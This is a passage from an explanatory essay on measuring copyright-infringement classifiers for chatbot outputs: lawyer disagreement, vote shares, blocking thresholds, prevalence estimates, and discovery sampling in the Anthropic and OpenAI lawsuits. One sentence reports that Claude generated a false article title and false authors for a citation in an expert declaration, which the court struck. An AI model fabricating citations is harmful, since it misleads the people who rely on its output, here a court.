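The forced choice gives a vote share of 0.4 for "infringing" and a gold label of "lawful", yet 70 of the 100 lawyers would accept "infringing". If the undecided lawyers had chosen the other label, the gold label would be "infringing", although nobody's opinion of the story had changed. An LLM judge whose outputs reflected the same mix of views as the lawyers' could still appear to disagree with them because it breaks ties differently.

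Guerdan and colleagues describe this with a model in three stages. Each rater has a stable response set, meaning the answers that person would consistently accept after careful thought. Inattention may change it into a different observed set. If the form allows only one answer, the rater then picks one from the observed set. In matrix form,

forced choices = F × E × stable response sets

where E contains the probabilities of each slip and F the probabilities of picking each answer from each set. The model assumes that E and F are the same for all raters of an item, which may not be true of lawyers. A copyright owner's lawyer and a defendant's lawyer might both be undecided about a story but break the tie in opposite directions.

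Many combinations of response sets can produce the same forced choices, so a developer cannot recover the sets from the choices alone. The missing piece is β, the probability that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the table, 30 of the 60 lawyers who chose "lawful" would also accept "infringing", so β is 0.5. Ignoring slips, the share who would accept "infringing" is

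0.4 + β × 0.6 = 0.7

An early version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested five commercial models on a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The researchers chose the best LLM judge by two methods. The first, which is the usual one, measured agreement with forced-choice gold labels, and the second allowed for several reasonable answers. The judge chosen by the first method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the second. In the final version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, the largest shortfall was 31%.

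"Worse" here means that the LLM judge would perform worse in use. One measure was how often it would agree with people on whether to block an output, if a company blocks any output for which more than a certain share of people would accept the label "toxic". In one task that involved rating the fluency of summaries, picking a model by a forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

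These results depend on assumed values of β for people, because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values based on those they measured in LLM judges, which ran from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency task. The experiments show that tie-breaking can lead a developer to choose the wrong model, but not how often it does so with real raters, let alone with lawyers.

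In the experiments, asking for both kinds of answer on just 100 items was enough to estimate β and to choose a classifier almost as well as with complete response sets, so developers do not need to relabel everything. When developers have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a measure that ranks classifiers in the same order as cross-entropy against the vote shares. They would rather developers avoid the problem by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it.

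For legal labels, response sets would also help distinguish two situations that look identical in a vote. If most lawyers accept both answers for the mapmaker story, they agree that the law is unsettled. If half accept only "infringing" and half accept only "lawful", each side thinks the other is wrong.

### Separate scores for clear and disputed items

Another approach keeps ordinary labels but reports results separately by how much people agreed. He and colleagues did this with the 400 descriptions of software changes. For ratings of how well the descriptions captured the changes, agreement with the raters' combined answer (Krippendorff's alpha) was as follows:

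| Scores from the six raters | Descriptions | GPT-4 | One rater against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 34 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| At most one point apart | 186 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Two or more points apart | 180 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| All | 400 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The overall figure of 0.41 describes none of the three groups well. GPT-4 was fairly reliable on the few descriptions that everyone agreed on and close to useless on nearly half of the rest. People also did badly on the disputed descriptions, so GPT-4's 0.15 has to be compared with the last column. Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.45 to 0.54 on this task, but 0.60 to 0.64 on judging how well the descriptions explained the reasons for a change, where GPT-4 scored 0.75.

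He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives disputed items less weight. It is 0 for a scorer who assigns ratings at random and 1 for a scorer who agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. An item's weight is

random scorer's average distance from the raters − raters' average distance from each other

or zero if this is negative. On how well descriptions explained the reasons for a change, the most disputed half of the items received 17% of the weight.

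This works less well for yes-or-no labels from a small panel. When five lawyers split three to two, two of them drawn at random disagree 60% of the time. A random scorer disagrees with them no more often than that, so the output always gets a weight of zero. In the ten-output example, all five disputed outputs would drop out, and classifiers A and B would both score a perfect 1, while C would score 0.18. The score exposes C's blunders, but it cannot show which classifier is better on outputs like the mapmaker story. Reporting clear and disputed outputs separately avoids this problem.

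### Whose votes count

Vote shares don't show how each lawyer voted. In the example, three lawyers might consider outputs 1 to 5 infringing while the other two choose outputs 1, 2, 6 and 7. Classifier A would then have a recall of 100% for the first three lawyers and 50% for the other two, or 80% on average. Alternatively, the lawyers might differ only in strictness. If two marked outputs 1 to 7, one marked 1 to 5, and two marked just 1 and 2, A's average recall would be 89%. The vote shares and the expected recall of 83% are the same in both cases, but A's labels match one school of thought over another only in the first.

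Researchers who want to keep this information train models to predict each annotator's answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements competition, which included this task. Fifteen teams worked on datasets about irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None of the datasets covered legal questions. Teams could predict the share of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's label, or both.

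The paraphrase data show how averages can mislead. Four people rated, on a scale from −5 to 5, whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?". They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average of 1.25 suggests a weak "yes", although two people answered "no" and the other two gave a strong "yes".

Several teams predicted each annotator's label first, then added up the predictions to get vote shares. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model examples of how each annotator had labeled other items, and found that the combined predictions were competitive with other ways of predicting the shares. A developer could do the same with a few copyright lawyers if each had labeled enough outputs to reveal a pattern.

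Jury learning goes further by letting the developer decide which annotators' judgments count. Mitchell Gordon and several of his coauthors on the disagreement deconvolution proposed it in 2022. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label an item. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example half women, and the system draws matching annotators, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. For copyright, the developer might ask for six lawyers who usually represent authors and six who usually represent technology companies.

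This makes the choice of panel visible. Otherwise, a developer who hired two strict lawyers and one lenient one would favor the strict view without telling anyone. But someone still has to justify the mix of jurors, and a verdict from predicted jurors is no better than the predictions, which tend to be worst for people with unusual views.

### Careless votes

Vote shares count a labeler's slip as an opinion. These slips distort recall most, because nearly all chatbot outputs are lawful. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with random slips, the classifier's true recall was 90%, and a majority vote of three labelers gave 78.7%. Expected recall would be only about 44%, however many labelers the developer hired. Their slips give the 950 lawful outputs an average vote share of 0.05, which lowers the classifier's score for not flagging outputs that no careful lawyer would call infringing.

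A majority vote is the better choice when most disagreement comes from experts' mistakes, and vote shares are better when most of it is reasonable. A developer can't use Dawid and Skene's algorithm to find out which is the case, because it treats a dissenting school of thought as a source of errors.

Asking people to check their labels is more promising. One of the competition's datasets, VariErr NLI, was made this way. Four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. In a second round, they made 7,732 judgments about whether each label and its explanation were valid. This round shows which of their own labels the annotators no longer accepted. Leonardelli and colleagues used only the first-round labels, so the competition's vote shares still included those errors.

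No check catches every mistake, but mistakes on disputed outputs affect expected precision less than precision measured against majority labels. Suppose a misleading summary of a ruling led one lawyer to vote that output 3 infringes, and the lawyer then withdraws the vote. The majority label changes, and classifier A's precision against the majority labels drops from 100% to 80%. Its expected precision drops only from 76% to 72%.

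### Small panels

Five lawyers are a small sample of the profession. If 60% of all copyright lawyers consider a story infringing, most of a random panel of five will vote "lawful" 32% of the time, and the panel will be unanimous 9% of the time. A classifier that correctly returned 60% would differ from the share of the panel voting "infringing" by 17 percentage points on average. With 50 lawyers, the average difference would still be five to six points. Human calibration scores from small panels therefore make classifiers look worse than they are.

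Expected precision does not have this bias, because it adds up vote shares, and panels that are too strict cancel out panels that are too lenient. Even one randomly chosen lawyer per output would give the right answer on average. A developer who can afford 1,000 labels gets a more precise estimate by asking one lawyer about each of 1,000 flagged outputs than by asking five lawyers about each of 200. Larger panels have other uses, such as separating clear outputs from disputed ones. Expected recall is nearly as robust in a large test set. Neither measure can correct for a panel that does not represent the profession, such as five partners from the same firm.

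Cross-entropy also rewards the right probability on average, however small the panel. The competition's organizers replaced it with distances because earlier research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For the irony task, they chose the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. With small panels, this distance can reward the wrong probability. If 90% of lawyers would call an output infringing, all five members of a panel will call it infringing 59% of the time, so a classifier will get the lowest average distance by returning 100% instead of 90%.

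### Whether law is a matter of votes

A more basic objection is that lawyers' votes do not determine whether an output is lawful. On Dworkin's view, most of the lawyers can be wrong. Suppose only one of the five knows of a binding appeal decision about a nearly identical story, and only that lawyer votes for infringement. The 0.2 vote share for infringement would be badly misleading.

Part of the reply is that expected precision measures only agreement with the panel. A figure of 76% means that lawyers on the panel would agree with a flag 76% of the time, not that 76% of the flagged outputs are unlawful or that a court would hold them so. A vote share also differs from the probability of a verdict. On the rough calculation for 12-person juries, a work that 60% of the public considers substantially similar would lose before 75% of juries.

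Courts with several judges settle cases by vote, but a four-to-three judgment binds the parties as firmly as a unanimous one. A developer whose labels record what the court held should therefore use the majority's answer. The vote share is more useful for estimating how a different panel might decide the next case.

The developer could make the votes better evidence about the law by having the lawyers label each output alone, exchange written reasons, and then vote again. The lawyer who knew of the binding decision would cite it, and the other four would probably change their labels after reading it, which would raise the vote share for that lawyer's label from 0.2 to 1. If the lawyers still split after reading all the same authorities, the second vote would record a disagreement about the law itself. Some lawyers might change their votes only to go along with a senior colleague, so the developer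 should withhold names from the written reasons and keep both sets of votes.

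## Setting thresholds and estimating how often outputs break the law

The developer has to either show the mapmaker story to the user or block it, no matter how the lawyers split on it. The developer may also want to know how many of the chatbot's outputs break the law. Errors matter differently in the two tasks, because a classifier with as many false alarms as misses gives the right total even if it blocks the wrong outputs.

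### Choosing a blocking threshold

Let p be the probability that an output would make the developer liable. Blocking the output is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and showing it is a mistake with probability p. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong block < p × cost of a miss

which rearranges to

p > cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

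Elkan (2001) gives a more general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

Suppose one lawyer in five thinks a story is unlawful, and the developer takes this to mean a 20% chance of liability. With a 10% threshold, blocking the story is the right decision, but it counts as a false positive against majority labels. The same thing happens with the ten outputs from the earlier example, whose chances of infringement ran from 1% to 95%. Here a wrong block costs 1 and a miss costs 9:

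| Block when the chance is above | Outputs blocked | Precision, court labels | Expected cost of wrong blocks | Expected cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 100% | 0.55 | 7.47 | 8.02 |
| 10% | 5 | 60% | 1.90 | 1.62 | 3.52 |
| 0% | 10 | 30% | 6.72 | 0 | 6.72 |

The 50% threshold has perfect precision and recall, but it leads to more than twice the loss of the 10% threshold. Even blocking every output would lead to a smaller loss than the 50% threshold.

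A developer can avoid this mismatch by labeling every output positive if its legal risk is above the threshold. Guerdan and colleagues also judge blocking decisions against a cutoff, and they call its level a "policy determination". The makers of Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, used a cutoff of 50% to decide which comments to call toxic.

The rule depends on a well-calibrated probability of liability, and a vote share may be a poor substitute. If one in five members of the public saw substantial similarity, the novelist would have only about a 1% chance of winning on that point under the rough jury calculation.

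People rarely sue over chatbot outputs. If p is the chance of losing in court, the cost of a miss has to account for the chance that the case reaches court. With damages of $100,000 and one lawsuit for every 100,000 infringing outputs, a miss costs the developer $1 on average. If annoying a user with a wrong block also costs $1, the threshold for blocking is p = 50%.

The developer could also pay a lawyer to review an output. If a review costs 0.3 on the table's scale and the lawyer always decides correctly, review is better than showing the output when p is above 3.3%, and better than blocking it when p is below 70%. A lawyer can often settle doubts about missing facts, such as whether the developer has a license. Review is worth less when lawyers reasonably disagree, because the decision depends on which lawyer reviews the output.

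### What wrong blocks cost

A parody has to copy enough of the original for readers to recognize it, and some book reviews include long quotations, so a classifier that detects similarity will tend to flag both. The classifier can still have high overall specificity. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lawful outputs are parodies, and a classifier blocks 11 of them and 39 of the other 980. Its specificity is 95%, although it blocks more than half of the parodies.

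Wrong blocks also differ in how much harm they do. If a hospital did suspend Dr. Varrow after two deaths, someone choosing a surgeon has good reason to want to know. Blocking such a true warning could do as much harm as showing a false one, which would justify a threshold of 50% for these statements even if the developer used 10% for song lyrics.

Companies may overlook these costs because other people bear them. If a wrong block costs the company $1 and a miss costs it $99, the company's threshold is 1%. Adding $10 to the cost of a wrong block for the loss to the user and other readers raises the threshold to 10%. Complaints are a poor measure of that loss. YouTube uploaders dispute only about one in 200 Content ID claims, and a chatbot user may never learn what a blocked reply said. Companies can undercount misses too, since a novelist or surgeon who never sues may still have been harmed.

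It is better for the lawyers who label outputs to report only the legal risk, since estimating it is their expertise. Labels that mix risk with caution are hard to use. If lawyers label an output with a 20% risk as infringing to be safe, and the developer then picks a low threshold for the same reason, the classifier will block far more than either intended. The company's policy staff should decide how much weight to give wrongly blocked outputs relative to missed infringements, after hearing from users and copyright owners. If the company published these weights, outsiders could dispute them without having to dispute the law.

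### Correcting the share of flagged outputs

To estimate how many outputs break the law, a developer could simply count the flags, but the count includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, correct for both:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 9.25% of outputs and has a recall of 90%. The estimate depends heavily on specificity:

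| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 97% | 7.2% |
| 95% | 5.0% |
| 93% | 2.7% |
| 90% | Below zero |

A difference of two percentage points in specificity nearly halves the estimate, and how labelers treat a few borderline outputs could easily produce a difference that large. Recall matters much less here. With specificity at 95%, raising recall from 80% to 100% lowers the estimate only from 5.7% to 4.5%.

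The correction cannot fix wrong labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 50 infringed, but the labelers marked an average of 87.5 as infringing. Measured against their labels, the classifier has a recall of 43.9% and a specificity of 94.1%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a prevalence of 8.75%, which is the labelers' rate, not the true 5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a classifier's answers on many outputs with human labels on a random sample of them. In its simplest form,

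estimate = share flagged among all outputs + (share labeled positive − share flagged) in the sample

Suppose the classifier flags 9.25% of a million outputs. Lawyers label a random sample of 1,000 from the million and mark 48 as infringing, while the classifier flags 90 of the same 1,000. The estimated infringement rate is 9.25% + (4.8% − 9.0%) = 5.05%.

With a classifier this prone to false alarms, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, no better than with the lawyers' labels alone. A refined version of the method gives the classifier less weight. The best weight here is about one half, which reduces the margin to about 1.0 point, the same as if the lawyers had labeled roughly 1,700 outputs and no classifier were used.

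The classifier makes the estimate more precise, but the lawyers' labels determine which outputs count as violations. If a strict panel marked 58 of the 1,000 outputs as violations and a lenient panel marked 38, the simple formula would give 6.05% and 4.05%. Labeling 100,000 outputs would shrink each panel's margin of error to about 0.14 percentage points but would not bring the two estimates closer. Guerdan and colleagues warn that the method relies on human ratings, so problems in collecting and combining them also make its results less reliable.

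They also point out that the method usually treats a single human rating per item as the gold label. They would count an item as positive if the share of people who would label it positive is above a cutoff. If there are 100 outputs, each of which one lawyer in five considers unlawful, averaging single ratings counts about 20 violations, a majority rule counts none, and a 10% cutoff counts all 100.

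### Five million Claude records

Courts have had to decide how large a sample of chatbot outputs should be. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics to train Claude and reproducing those lyrics in its outputs. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan Van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of prompts and outputs, and barred it from later calling the sample unrepresentative.

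The two sides agreed on a 95% confidence level and, for the purpose of the calculation, an expected prevalence of 0.006%. They disagreed on the relative margin of error, as Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) shows. The usual formula is

sample size = 1.96² × (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × margin²)

The margin is relative, so 25% of 60 expected records means plus or minus 15.

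| | Relative margin | Records | Expected relevant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 25% | 1 million | 60 ± 15 |
| The judge's order | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 ± 34 |
| The publishers' proposal | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 ± 74 |

The publishers argued that a small sample would miss rare events, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to search for their lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had alleged massive infringement but were now treating requests for lyrics as very rare.

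In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Van Keulen chose a margin of error that both sides' experts accepted as statistically valid. She also struck out part of the Anthropic expert's declaration because Claude had generated a false article title and false authors for one citation. Half the records had to come from the four weeks before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it. An estimate of the overall rate would therefore have to weight each half by how much people used Claude in that period.

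The 11.3% margin covers only random sampling error. The publishers themselves called the data "subjective", and if one lawyer found 200 infringing outputs in the five million records and another found 300 in the same records, a larger sample would not show which count was right.

A filing by Anthropic (2025) quotes the court as saying that the publishers intended to use statistics from the sample to show that Claude's safeguards were ineffective. The publishers also relied on prompts written by their own investigators. In May 2025, Van Keulen let them withhold prompts that had not produced useful evidence. *Split decision* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that by December she had ordered them to hand over the unsuccessful prompts from after the lawsuit began. Without those prompts, nobody could tell how many attempts it had taken to produce the infringing outputs.

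Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Claude's outputs indisputably copied the publishers' lyrics. The two sides were still arguing over summary judgment at the end of August, when the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supported Anthropic.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news publishers obtained a larger sample in their lawsuits against OpenAI. An earlier protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* had used the Concord figures for two samples of five million rows each. OpenAI had to search those samples for the publishers' names, their websites and the word "paywall". This kind of search misses copied text that doesn't name a publisher.

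The publishers then asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only those involving the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a magistrate judge rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and that Judge Stein affirmed her orders. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations without the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. Estimating prevalence also requires these conversations, because they make up most of the denominator.

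The conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In a letter, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers' expert had expected 0.001% to 0.006% of them, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain relevant information.

OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying. The publishers' experts ran their own analyses, and OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) lists the results:

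| Expert for | Rate of word-for-word copying |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% |
| The New York Times and Daily News publishers | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% |

At The Intercept's rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than one case, so its expert must have searched a larger set. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports a total of 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations. Even the count of 24 is imprecise, because chance alone could easily produce from 15 to 36 cases in a sample with the same underlying rate.

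Experts hired by the two sides labeled these outputs for copied wording, not for infringement. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words. Both would break the 25-word policy from the earlier example, but a court might well consider copying 29 words from a factual news report lawful. OpenAI notes that deciding whether a particular output is substantially similar to an article would require a separate analysis.

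Cases this rare would be hard to find with an automated classifier. One with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations, far more than the 24 real matches.

OpenAI's expert also ran prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. But even if the outputs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.0044%, about 37 times the rate in the conversations. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts designed to force copying, and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of their clients' articles. Neither experiment measures how often ordinary users receive copied text.

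In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers argue that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, after deletions and processing errors, and that the resulting sample underrepresents conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which the court called "unusable". The publishers say a later version still hid many of their names and web addresses. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT copied their work systematically. OpenAI denies the accusations, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

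The two million replaced conversations probably cannot explain the low count by themselves. To bring the total up to 200, they would need to contain copied text at least 66 times as often as the rest. The redactions could matter more, because they may have hidden matches anywhere in the sample.

The sanctions motion was still pending in September, when both sides asked Judge Stein to rule without a trial. PPC Land reports that the publishers are holding back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs until the court decides that motion. For copying in the training data, the Times and the Daily News publishers ask the judge to rule only on the clear cases, where at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences match and the texts share a 16-word sequence. They would leave the rest to a jury. In November, Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the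 judge would soon take up the fair use question.

A perfect count of copied wording would still miss outputs like the mapmaker story, which mostly copies a plot. To look for those, lawyers would have to read conversations with no word-for-word match. If they read 10,000 at random and found no infringement, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. That would be 6,000 conversations in the full sample, or 250 times the number of matches OpenAI's expert found.
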